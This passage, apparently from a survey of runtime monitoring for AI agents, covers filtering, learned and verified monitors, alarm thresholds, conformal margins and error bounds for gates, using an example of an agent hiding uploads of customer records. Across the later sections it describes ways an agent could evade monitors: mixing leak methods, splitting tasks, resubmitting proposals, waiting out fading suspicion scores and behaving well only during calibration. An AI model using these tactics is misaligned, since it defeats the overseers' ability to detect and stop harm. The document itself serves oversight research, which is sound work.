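Because paths that conflict with the record start over, only paths that fit it finish, so the chance of ending in "bad" is the risk given the record. For the company, each attempt finishes as a leaking job with probability 0.02*q*², finishes as a clean one with probability 0.0098, and otherwise starts again. Choosing *q* = 0.9 gives the maximum risk, 62%. The last step is a linear programming problem, solvable in polynomial time, but the memory required grows with the length of the record.

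Junges and colleagues tested both methods on eight models of aircraft landings, robots with limited batteries and robots avoiding each other. For each model, they generated 50 random records of up to 500 observations and allowed one second per observation. Filtering that kept only the corners completed 226 of the 400 full-length records, compared with 16 for filtering that kept every belief it generated. The new algorithm completed 351 or 375, depending on the solver. Model size was a poor guide to difficulty. Corner filtering completed all 50 records for a model with 377,101 states but only one for a model with 2,161, where many more hidden states fitted each record. The tests measured speed, and the simulated systems made their choices at random, so the results do not show how useful a worst-case estimate would be against an agent that hides its actions.

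### Monitors verified in advance

A company may prefer a small, fixed program to one that recalculates probabilities during every job. In its original model, where *q* is always 0.9, the fixed program only needs to subtract the number of low readings from the number of high ones. The probability of a leak exceeds 50% exactly when the difference is at least two.

van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, generate such programs automatically and prove them correct. A correct monitor raises an alarm for every record whose risk is above one threshold and for no record whose risk is below another, up to a maximum length. The two thresholds may be equal. In their example, a car's sensor cannot distinguish an icy road from having left the road. After the readings *dry, icy, icy*, the probability that the car has left the road is 13/22, or 59%, while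 after *dry, icy* it is 10%. A monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for a threshold of 25% and records of up to three readings.

Their tool, ToVer, alternates between learning and checking. A learning algorithm selects individual records, computes their risk by filtering, and uses the results to propose a monitor. A verifier then searches all records up to the maximum length for one that the monitor classifies wrongly. If it finds one, the learning algorithm uses it to improve the monitor. The method requires the complete hidden Markov model, with every probability known, but no data from the real system.

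Van der Maas and Junges compared ToVer with a version that replaced the verifier with up to 100,000 randomly sampled records. The sampled version missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks but raised no false alarms. ToVer's monitors were correct in every case it completed, and one proof covered about 10²² records. But checking a monitor is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. For a driving model with just three states, checking took at most a second for records of up to 10 readings and about 20 minutes for records of up to 25.

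"Correct" here refers to the estimated risk, not the outcome. At a 50% threshold, a correct monitor for the company's two-batch jobs would still pass the 19% of leaking jobs that don't give two high readings.

### Monitors learned from data

Companies will rarely know every probability in advance. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues learn an interval for each transition probability instead of a single number. The intervals start out nearly as wide as possible and narrow as data arrives. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals, which it computes in polynomial time with a version of the algorithm that restarts conflicting paths.

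If the true model lies within the intervals, the monitor provably never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. If the learner has the right set of states, the intervals also provably converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit. Neither result ensures that intervals learned from a finite sample contain the true probabilities.

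The learner also needs runs that show the hidden states, and the full method needs a simulator that can restart from chosen states to collect more data where the estimates are least certain. The company would have to run scripts in a test environment that records every upload. If the agent behaved differently there, the intervals could be narrow but wrong.

The experiments compared the interval monitor with an ordinary learned hidden Markov model and two methods that predict risk directly from observations. In one robot benchmark, the ordinary model understated the risk for almost half the records, while the interval monitor almost always overstated it. On all but the largest benchmarks, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous records than the ideal monitor at every threshold, with one exception, and its false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The two direct methods were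 much less accurate, although one was designed for systems without random dynamics.

The exception was a version of the board game snakes and ladders in which the learner lacked some of the state variables. In that version, the interval monitor sometimes understated the risk, though less often than the ordinary model. On the largest benchmarks, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and one benchmark didn't finish within 12 hours. These results matter for AI agents because their relevant states are harder to list than the squares on a board.

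### How a bad estimate shows itself

Estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 62% of the jobs given a 62% probability of leaking do leak. The company can check this by opening the scripts from a sample of past jobs. The sample should include jobs with low estimates, because auditing only the alarms would never reveal a leak that raised no alarm.

Suppose the company audits 100 jobs with two high readings and finds 16 leaks instead of the expected 62 or so. Perhaps the readings within a job are not independent, because a software update that raises traffic in one batch usually raises it in the next too. If the second reading only repeated the first, two high readings would be no stronger evidence than one, and the correct probability would be 15.5%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes the same fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, which assume independence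 and usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, though they still tend to rank cases in the right order.

If the audit finds 90 leaks instead, leaking scripts may have become more common. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when only the base rate has changed. If the share of leaking jobs rises from 2% to 10% and the counter works as before, a job with two high readings has a 90% probability of leaking.

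A monitor that ranks cases well can still make serious errors once a threshold is set for raising alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One monitor scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases and therefore treats the test as too small to be conclusive.

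### Choosing an alarm threshold

Suppose a miss costs *M* more than catching the leak would have, and a false alarm costs *F* more than leaving a clean job alone. If the probability of a leak is *p*, staying silent has an expected cost of *pM* and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The overseer should therefore raise an alarm when

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Elkan derives this rule. The company should raise an alarm after a single high reading if a miss is at least 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, it should raise an alarm for every job before seeing any readings. When the estimate is a range, a cautious overseer compares its upper end with the threshold and accepts the extra false alarms.

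A manual review gives the overseer a third option. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that this creates two thresholds if reviews are cheap enough and never wrong. If a review costs *C*, the overseer should let the job continue when *p* is below *C*/*M*, stop it when *p* is above 1 − *C*/*F*, and order a review in between. With costs of 20 for a miss (*M*), 4 for wrongly stopping a job (*F*) and 1 for a review (*C*), the company would review jobs with probabilities between 5% and 75%. It would review a job after one or two high readings and stop it after three. The reviewer would have to read the script, because checking the same counter again would add no information.

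These rules require calibrated probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the loss from a system's decisions in units of one review, counting a wrong automatic action as ten. Under that weighting, the system should act alone only if it is at least 90% confident. For a well-calibrated model, this threshold gave a loss of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to data. For a poorly calibrated model the loss was 0.99, and a standard correction to its probabilities reduced it to 0.79.

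An overseer that doesn't trust its probabilities can treat them as mere scores and set the alarm threshold from labelled past runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen limit as long as new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones. An agent that changes its behaviour breaks this condition. The method also cannot improve a weak signal. Detection was close to 100% on a dataset the underlying classifier had been trained for, but stayed below 80% on one it had not been trained for.

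Gao calculates that the overseer needs at least 59 independent cases labelled clean to be 95% confident that a threshold gives no more than 5% false alarms. With fewer, even a threshold above every observed score would not give that confidence. The overseer also has to decide whether the 5% applies to each check or to each job, since ten independent checks at 5% each would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of clean jobs.

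Which of these rates to limit depends on what an alarm does. If it halts the whole agent, one false alarm can ruin a long job, so the threshold has to be stricter than for flagging a single call. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector looked for individual calls in which an agent leaked. With the stricter threshold, it caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak, far fewer than with the threshold for single calls.

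## Predicting violations before they happen

A monitor can reach a correct verdict too late to prevent the violation. In the two-batch job, the lock file proved the leak only after both batches had left the company. Even a monitor with the agent's view would have detected it only at the first *send*, and nobody can take back an upload. A predictive monitor estimates whether a violation will happen within a stated number of future steps. It uses filtering to estimate the job's present state, then predicts what will follow from that state.

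### What it means to predict a violation

An overseer can predict violations *D* steps ahead if, whenever a violation is *D* steps away, it already knows that one is coming. An exercise in Bollig's lecture notes compares three ways to make this precise:

- Exact time: whenever a violation is exactly *D* steps away, the overseer knows that it is exactly *D* steps away.
- Within *D*: whenever a violation is at most *D* steps away, the overseer knows that it is at most *D* steps away.
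- Eventually: whenever a violation is exactly *D* steps away, the overseer knows that one will happen, now or later.

This example sets *D* = 2 and assumes the overseer can count steps even when it cannot see what happens in them. The violation is a hidden upload, which happens at most once per job. The log shows the start and end of each job and any *pack* command, which bundles records into a single file. Each row of the table describes a different system.

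| When uploads happen | Exact time | Within 2 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two steps after every *pack*, and never otherwise | holds | holds | holds |
| Two or three steps after every *pack*, and never otherwise | fails | fails | holds |
| At step 2 or 3 of every job, which closes one step later | fails | holds | holds |
| At step 2 of some jobs, with no earlier sign | holds | fails | holds |

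The last row shows a weakness in two of the definitions. They hold even though the overseer gets no warning, because the upload happens at step 2 and the job has no moment two steps earlier.

"Exact time" and "within *D*" each imply "eventually", but neither implies the other. In this example, they can differ only if an upload can happen in the first *D* steps. If every upload comes later, an overseer that always knows when an upload is at most *D* steps away can also work out its exact time. The company only needs "eventually" to decide whether to stop a job, as long as something else protects the first *D* steps.

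A warning that an upload will "eventually" happen might come long before the upload. *Interval Predictability in Discrete Event Systems* (2015) therefore adds an upper limit. A system is (*i*, *j*)-predictable if a warning always comes at least *i* steps before the fault and the fault follows within *j* steps. A system whose uploads come two or three steps after *pack* is (2, 3)-predictable.

### When every continuation leads to a violation

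The monitor that tracks possible traces can already predict some violations, because it compares complete traces, including events that haven't happened yet. The lock file gave no advance warning only because it appeared after the leak. Under Yin's general condition, the overseer can predict a fault once every state that fits its observations is an indicator state, meaning one from which a fault is certain to follow within a finite number of steps. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) requires an alarm before every fault and no false alarms. No monitor can meet both requirements if a run one step away from a fault looks the same as a run that can still avoid one.

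*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated rover inspecting a nuclear waste store. The rover visits waypoints and measures radiation. After an orange or red reading, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The tool checks each event against a model of the rover, then searches the model for continuations that satisfy the rule and for ones that break it. If no satisfying continuation remains, it reports a violation. The table gives the position in the record where the tool reached each conclusion and the position where the rover's events made that conclusion explicit.

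| Mission | Conclusion | Tool | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | The rover will visit every waypoint | 17 | 25 |
| No hazard | The mission will finish | 25 | 25 |
| Red reading | The mission will not finish | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | The rover will abort | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading | The mission will not finish | 13 | 15 |

Over 27 runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, most of it for prediction. This time rose steeply with the size of the model. In artificial models where most states were connected, prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds per event with 10 states and over 700 milliseconds with 200 states. The 200-state models also needed more than six minutes of preparation. The warning time depended on how much of the future was already fixed. When 20 forced events followed the decisive one, the tool gave its result 21 events early.

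These predictions assume that the rover behaves as the model describes. When it kept inspecting after a red reading, the tool rejected the run at the first illegal event, without advance warning. Prediction is harder for an AI agent, because its system model has to include everything the agent could choose to do. As long as the agent can still decline to upload the records, a violation isn't certain. The company can be certain of one only after the agent has committed itself, for example by starting a script that it can't stop. Even then, the company would need a visible sign that this script leaks the records.

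### Learning to predict from partial observations

A monitor can also learn from past runs which observations tend to come before a violation. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) trained neural networks to predict whether a simulated system would reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, from 1 to 20 depending on the system. One of the six systems was a helicopter with 28 state variables. The network received only noisy altitude readings and had to predict whether the altitude would fall below zero within five steps.

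One design predicted the outcome directly from the observations. Another first reconstructed the hidden states, after training on runs where the true states were available. Reconstruction raised accuracy from 96.3% to 98.4% for a pendulum and from 99.6% to 99.8% for the helicopter. A separate classifier then rejected predictions that looked unreliable. With the reconstruction design, it rejected about 9% of predictions, including most of the wrong ones.

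All six systems were deterministic, so exact knowledge of the present state would have been enough to predict the future. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) still described partial observation of nondeterministic systems as an open problem. The interval models discussed earlier now handle random transitions, but an agent can also change its behaviour in response to the monitor.

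More recent work has improved estimates of the parts of the current state that a monitor cannot observe directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to infer quantities such as the clearance around a vehicle from small overhead images. The same network can be used to check many rules, such as "the vehicle has kept a safe distance for the last 16 steps", without retraining for each. These rules concern the past, so the monitor does not forecast violations, but a forecast would need this kind of estimate as its starting point.

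### Watching a quantity that should fall on average

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will behave well by finding a quantity that falls on average at every step. The proof is called a supermartingale certificate, because a supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) monitor whether the quantity actually falls once the system is in use. An alarm means that the reason for expecting good behaviour no longer holds. It may come long before anything goes wrong, but it does not forecast a particular violation.

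In their example, a robot starts at distance 10 from a target. At each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and slips 0.01 back with probability 1/4. The distance therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot will eventually arrive. If the robot meets a slope and slips more often, the proof may fail. One slip is weak evidence, so the monitor accumulates evidence by placing bets:

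1. It starts with a wealth of 1.
2. At each step it stakes part of its wealth on a slip. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward move multiplies it by 0.875.
3. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

If slips have probability 1/4, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the robot runs. If half the steps are slips, the wealth grows by about 10% per step and typically reaches 20 after about 30 steps.

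The company can run the same kind of test on its counter by multiplying the wealth by 9 after a high reading and dividing it by 9 after a low one. In a clean job the expected multiplier is again 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. The wealth passes 20 when high readings outnumber low ones by two, which happens in at most 1 in 81 clean jobs, however many batches they have. This limit does not depend on the 2% base rate or on how a leaking script behaves.

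Limiting false alarms does not ensure detection. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller by 5%, each version of their monitor caught fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every version caught all 50, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. In a simulated building with extra heat loss, violations occurred only in some states. A monitor that gave more weight to observations from similar states caught every run, while versions that ignored similarity caught none.

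The method also assumes that the monitor sees the states it needs to calculate the quantity. An overseer with a partial view would have to find a suitable quantity that it can calculate from what it sees. For an agent on an open-ended task, such a quantity may be hard to find at all.

### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to any forecast, based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose the company's counter reports megabytes, and a rule limits each job to 50 MB of outgoing traffic. After the first batch, a model forecasts the job's total. In nine past jobs, the actual total minus the forecast was

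−6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8 MB.

If the new job comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the errors are ranked, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the largest past error, 8 MB. Adding 8 MB to the forecast therefore gives an upper limit that holds with 90% probability. A job with a forecast of 40 MB has a limit of 48 MB and may continue, but a forecast of 45 MB gives a limit of 53 MB, and the monitor raises an alarm.

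For a general error rate α and *N* past runs, the margin is the error in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up and counting from the smallest. A 95% guarantee would need the error in position 10, but there are only nine here, so the company would need at least 19 past jobs. The formula requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It works even with a poor forecasting model, though the margins will be wide.

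The 90% is an average over possible samples of past jobs, so an unlucky sample can give too small a margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter guarantee that addresses this. By its formula, a company needs at least 150 runs to be 95% sure that its own sample gives a valid 90% margin.

The guarantee also holds only on average across jobs. If 2% of jobs leak, a monitor that labels every job clean is right 98% of the time, so it meets a 90% guarantee while missing every leak. To limit misses, the company has to calibrate on leaking jobs alone, and it may have few of them.

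A monitor can certify fewer moments as safe when its guarantee must cover a whole run instead of a single moment. Hoxha and colleagues tested a rule that held 62% of the time on driving data from Waymo, a self-driving car company. One of their monitors certified 32.6% of moments as safe when the guarantee covered a randomly chosen moment, but only 4.3% when it had to cover every moment of a scene.

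### When the agent stops behaving like its past runs

Suppose the company retrains its agent, and every job now sends 6 MB more than before while the model's predictions stay the same. Three of the nine errors would then exceed the 8 MB margin, so the company's "90%" limit would hold for only about two thirds of jobs.

The model makes its forecast after the first batch, so an agent trying to exceed the limit could do more damage by keeping that batch small and sending most of the traffic later. The forecast would stay low, and the overseer could not use errors from ordinary jobs to estimate how large the new error could be.

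Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that the guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between old and new behaviour. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two behaviours. If it is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes at least 85%. If an agent abandons its old behaviour entirely, the distance can reach 1, which leaves no guarantee.

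The analysis also covers the case where people or programs respond to the predictor and its designers keep retraining it on their responses. Let *L* be an upper limit on how much behaviour shifts per unit of change in the predictor. If *L* is below 1, a valid guarantee is possible but requires about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data as when behaviour doesn't shift (4 times for *L* = 0.5 and 100 times for *L* = 0.9). If *L* is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite sample can guarantee predictions that are both valid and informative in every such environment.

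In the model of strategic behaviour, *L* is large when an agent can easily alter what the predictor measures, for example by splitting or delaying its traffic without penalty. The impossibility result concerns the worst environment, so a particular agent may still be predictable, but the company would need evidence of that from outside the calibration runs.

### Repairing the guarantee

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and Mirzaeedodangeh et al. review several ways to deal with changed behaviour, each of which replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

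| Repair | What the overseer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to past runs that resemble the new ones | Old runs include the new kinds of behaviour, and the overseer can estimate how much more common each has become |
| Widen the margin to allow for the change | Behaviour shifts by no more than a known amount |
| Recalibrate on fresh runs after each change | The agent behaves the same way during calibration and afterwards |
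| Adjust the margin after each error | The overseer learns the true outcomes, and a long-run average is good enough |

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues combine new runs with a wider margin. In their example, a car starts with a cautious plan that allows for a pedestrian straying up to two metres from the predicted path. The car's designers measure how far pedestrians actually stray under that plan and calculate a new distance. Before changing the plan, they add to it the largest effect the change could have on a pedestrian's path. The guarantee can therefore hold after every update. However, it needs a safe starting plan and known limits on how sharply the car and pedestrian respond, and a company would struggle to find such limits for a retrained language model.

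Recalibration is the most practical fix after an ordinary update, but an agent that recognises calibration runs could behave well only during them. Adjusting the margin after each error avoids assumptions about how behaviour changes, but gives a weaker guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that a guarantee for each single prediction is impossible when the data can be completely arbitrary. A low average error rate over a year could still include a miss on every leak. The company also learns about most missed leaks only through audits, so it would adjust the margin too late. A guarantee that holds for every agent must come from limiting how the agent can affect the overseer's evidence.

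### Choosing how far ahead to look

A warning must come early enough to leave time for a response. If a reviewer needs three steps to inspect a script, a warning two steps ahead is too late unless the company can pause the job. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) treats earlier warning as better, which makes sense under a definition that allows no false alarms. But when predictions are only probable, earlier signs are usually less specific.

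Suppose every leaking job shows three signs in the log. The agent lists the customer directory five steps before the upload, packs the records two steps before and opens an outside connection one step before. Clean jobs show the same signs less often. Among 1,000 jobs, 20 of them leaking, alarms based on each sign would give these results:

| Sign | Steps of warning | Clean jobs showing it | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
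|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists directory | 5 | 20% | 196 | 9% |
| Packs records | 2 | 2% | about 20 | about 51% |
| Opens connection | 1 | 0.1% | about 1 | about 95% |

With the earlier costs of 20 for a miss, 4 for wrongly stopping a job and 1 for a review, a review is worthwhile when the probability of a leak is between 5% and 75%. The directory listing justifies a review, but only the connection justifies stopping the job. If a review takes three steps, the company should start it at the directory listing. The resulting 216 reviews would cost 216 in total, compared with 400 for missing all 20 leaks. If the company could finish a review within two steps, it should wait for *pack* and carry out about 40 reviews.

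The company should measure these rates on past runs at several horizons, counting a warning as successful only if it leaves enough time to respond. It should repeat the measurement after each change to the agent, since an agent that learns to skip the directory listing removes the earliest warning. If the agent can decide to upload at the last step with no earlier sign, a longer horizon only adds false alarms. The company then needs a gate, a monitor that must approve an action before the agent can carry it out.

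## Finding the error rates the overseer cannot get below

A gate must decide before the agent acts, using only the evidence available by then. Suppose the company puts a gate in front of its customer records. Before a script can access them, the gate runs it on dummy batches and takes a counter reading for each batch. Assume for now that leaking scripts treat dummy records like real ones, so each reading is high with probability 0.9 for a leaking script and 0.1 for a clean one. Approving a leaking script is a miss, and rejecting a clean one is a false alarm. Better software might reduce both error rates, but only to a limit that depends on the readings.

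### How different two situations look

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that every such gate obeys

miss rate + false-alarm rate + δ ≥ 1

Here δ is the total variation distance between what the gate observes for a leaking script and for a clean one, that is, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the gate can make only finitely many observations *z*, then

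δ = ½ Σ | P_leak(*z*) − P_clean(*z*) |

The distance is 0 if the two cases look exactly alike, and 1 if no observation can occur in both. The proof takes three steps:

1. The gate approves a leaking script with probability equal to the miss rate.
2. It approves a clean script with probability 1 minus the false-alarm rate.
3. Approval depends only on what the gate observes, so these two probabilities differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − false-alarm rate ≤ miss rate + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

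As before, neither random choices nor greater intelligence helps a monitor whose view stays the same.

With one reading, δ is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the error rates sum to at least 0.2. A gate that rejects a script when the reading is high achieves this minimum, missing 10% of leaking scripts and rejecting 10% of clean ones. With three readings, the event "at least two are high" best separates the scripts. It has probability 0.972 for a leaking script and 0.028 for a clean one, so δ is 0.944 and the error rates sum to at least 0.056.

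The inequality behind the gate theorem is much older than the theorem. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives a version named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, in which the larger of the two error rates is at least (1 − δ)/2. Wan and colleagues describe the δ = 0 case of their result as the statistical form of a condition that Lin and Wonham published in 1988, which requires that a controller never need different decisions for event sequences it cannot tell apart.

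Choosing tests well may increase δ. For linear sensors with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that an upper bound on δ grows with the square root of the number of observations. But if no test distinguishes the two situations, δ stays at zero no matter how many tests the gate runs. For example, a script that uploads only real customer records would pass any number of tests that use dummy records.

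### The price of fewer misses

The bound applies to the sum of the error rates, but the company may care much more about misses. For a fixed source of evidence, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the best rule is to reject the scripts whose readings point most strongly to a leak and decide borderline cases at random. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to gates for AI agents and concludes that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better.

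| Readings | δ | Lowest sum of error rates | Lowest false-alarm rate with at most 5% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 2.6% |

If the gate gets one reading per script and rejects every script with a high reading, it still misses 10% of leaking scripts. To miss only 5%, it must also reject half of the scripts with a low reading, most of which might be clean.

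The second reading doesn't increase δ, because a high reading and a low reading cancel out. It doesn't reduce false alarms at a 10% miss rate, but at a 5% miss rate it cuts them from 55% to 15%. This agrees with Ray's result that finer information never makes the best trade-off worse but may improve it only at some miss rates. The company should choose the miss rate it can accept before deciding whether another reading is worth adding.

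### When a violation looks like ordinary work

An agent can also reduce δ by making high readings less likely while it leaks. If it lowers their probability to 0.5, one reading has a distance of 0.4, and the error rates sum to at least 0.6. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the distance is 0 for any number of readings, and the error rates sum to at least 1. A gate that catches 90% of these leaking scripts must then reject at least 90% of clean ones. Ignoring the counter and rejecting 90% of all scripts at random would work at least as well.

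An agent with several ways to leak can also mix them at random. Suppose that clean scripts give a high reading half the time, while one way of leaking always gives a high reading and another always gives a low one. Each way of leaking is at distance 0.5 from a clean script. But if the agent tosses a coin before each batch to choose between them, the readings have the same distribution as those from clean scripts, and the distance is 0. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) explains that, in general, when each side is a set of possible behaviours, the relevant distance is between the two sets after adding to each all random mixtures of its members. For finitely many possible readings, the lowest sum of worst-case errors is 1 minus that distance, by a 1955 theorem of Kraft, who credited Le Cam.

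Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested the zero-distance case with language-model agents. Each task came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as a policy line or an owner's message, that determined whether a certain action was authorised. Until the agent read that fact, both versions gave every monitor the same evidence. For violations before that point, monitors ranked a violating run above an authorised one 48% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Immediately after the agent read the fact, a monitor reading its internal activations ranked cases correctly 58% of the time. Once the agent had finished reasoning but had not yet acted, this rose to 94%. A gate placed just before the action therefore had much better evidence than one placed earlier.

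An attacker can also split a harmful task across several jobs. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the monitor is just as likely to see any given sequence of views during the attack as during a harmless series of jobs. However capable the monitor is, it will then detect the attack exactly as often as it raises a false alarm. A longer history of the same views does not help, but other evidence can, such as a record of who authorised each job. Splitting a task does not always create this situation, because the monitor may see the pieces together when the agent recalls them.

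### Repeated proposals

These error rates apply to one decision, but an agent can respond to a rejection by submitting another script. In an example by Wan and colleagues, every proposal is bad and the gate wrongly approves each one with probability 5%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate, since many ordinary systems generate several candidates and use the first that passes.

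The increase depends on how the errors are related. If no two proposals would ever pass together, the chance that one of *k* proposals passes is *k* × 5%, so one of 20 is certain to pass. If the same evidence decides every proposal, the chance stays at 5%. Resubmitting the same script does not raise the chance if the gate reuses its first set of readings.

Wu and colleagues make the same calculation for repeated jobs. If failures are independent, a defence that works 95% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 rounds. But in their experiment, attacks on a defence that examined each job separately succeeded in 2.9% of series with 5 rounds, 6.2% with 10 and 6.2% with 20. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have kept rising after 10 rounds, so a company should treat the formula as a warning and check it against its own system.

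A stricter test can offset the added risk from repeated attempts. To keep the total miss probability below 5% over 50 proposals, the company can limit the miss probability for each proposal to 0.1%. This works regardless of how the errors are related. With three readings, the gate would have to reject any script with even one high reading. It would then reject 27% of clean scripts, compared with 2.6% when it judged a single proposal at a 5% miss rate.

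The gate must also enforce the limit of 50. A suspicion score that fades with time is a poor substitute, because an agent can wait for it to fall. Wu and colleagues tested a gate that blocked an action while the score was at least 0.5, with the score falling by 30% per round. After an event raised the score to 0.8, the gate still blocked the action one quiet round later. After two quiet rounds the score was 0.39, and attacks succeeded 97% of the time. A score that never faded blocked all these attacks, but the system had no way to clear it after a false alarm. In a separate test with such a score, no series of tasks was completed in full.

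A rejection may also change what the agent tries next. Ray constructs two systems with the same gate error rates and the same behaviour when no gate is present, but after a rejection one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The overseer cannot tell the two systems apart by observing runs without the gate. In an experiment with 389 tasks, a strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. A more lenient gate stopped 29, and 22 others succeeded only when it was present. A company should therefore test its gate with the agent running behind it, as well as on recorded proposals.

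### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate first compute a complete set of approved actions, and that its designers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. The agent can then choose from the set by any method without increasing the risk.

Suppose hundreds of scripts send records to the same backup server, and they are all safe if the server belongs to the company. If the server is an outside one, the gate has a 5% chance of accepting it on the available evidence. If the gate uses that evidence to approve or reject all the scripts together, the probability that it approves any unsafe script is at most 5%. Trying more scripts doesn't improve the agent's chance of getting an unsafe one approved, because every wrong approval would come from the same mistake about the server.

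If each script needs a separate test, the company still has to accept more false alarms to be more certain of catching every leak. For ten leaking scripts with independent 5% miss rates, the risk of missing at least one is again about 40%. Limiting each miss rate to 0.5% would keep that risk below 5%.

The general method starts with a confidence set, which contains the true situation with a chosen probability. The gate approves only actions that are acceptable in every situation in that set. The chosen probability must apply to all the uncertain quantities together. If the gate uses 13 independent 95% intervals, the chance that all of them are correct is only 51%. Widening each interval from ±1.96 to about ±2.89 standard errors brings the overall chance back to 95%.

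Wan and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee holds even for an agent that knows the true situation, sees the approved set and looks for a mistake. Its best chance of carrying out an unsafe action equals the probability that the set contains one. The company can therefore retrain or replace the agent without repeating the safety argument for the gate. Risks from successive decisions still add up, so with 20 decisions at 0.1% each and a 1% chance that some other part of the safety design fails, the total is at most 3%. A confidence set valid for the whole run can replace the separate risks with one overall risk.

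The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has no way round the gate. It also cannot add actions to the approved set through unverified claims, for example by reporting high confidence.
- A separately certified fallback takes over when the gate rejects a proposal. Stopping a script may be safe for a batch job but harmful halfway through a database migration.
- The designers know which actions are acceptable in each situation.
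- The confidence set is valid for every agent. Conformal prediction calibrated on one agent's runs does not by itself ensure this.

The third assumption is probably the hardest to meet for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because nobody can list all their effects.

### Acting safely without resolving the ambiguity

If leaking and clean scripts look the same, the gate cannot identify the leaking ones. The company can still prevent a leak in three ways, which Wan and colleagues describe for systems in general:

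- Exclude the dangerous situation by design. A firewall that blocks all outside connections prevents the upload whether or not the script attempts it.
- Allow only actions that are safe in every remaining situation. The company could run the script on records from which it has removed all customer data.
- Fall back when no such action exists. The company could reject the script and use an older one that it has already checked.

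These are the only options for an overseer that accepts no risk from an unresolved situation. An overseer with a risk budget could also approve the script and accept a known chance of a leak.

Requiring an action to be safe in every remaining situation can leave the agent with few permitted actions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) finds that a rule of this kind can be too conservative to be useful, because it gives a very unlikely situation as much weight as a likely one. The paper studies systems such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. Its alternative allows an action if the probability that the action is acceptable stays above a threshold under every estimate that fits the evidence. This method requires an exact model of how the system moves and reliable limits on the camera's error rates. The version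 with a proven guarantee worked on smaller models but was too slow for the largest ones.

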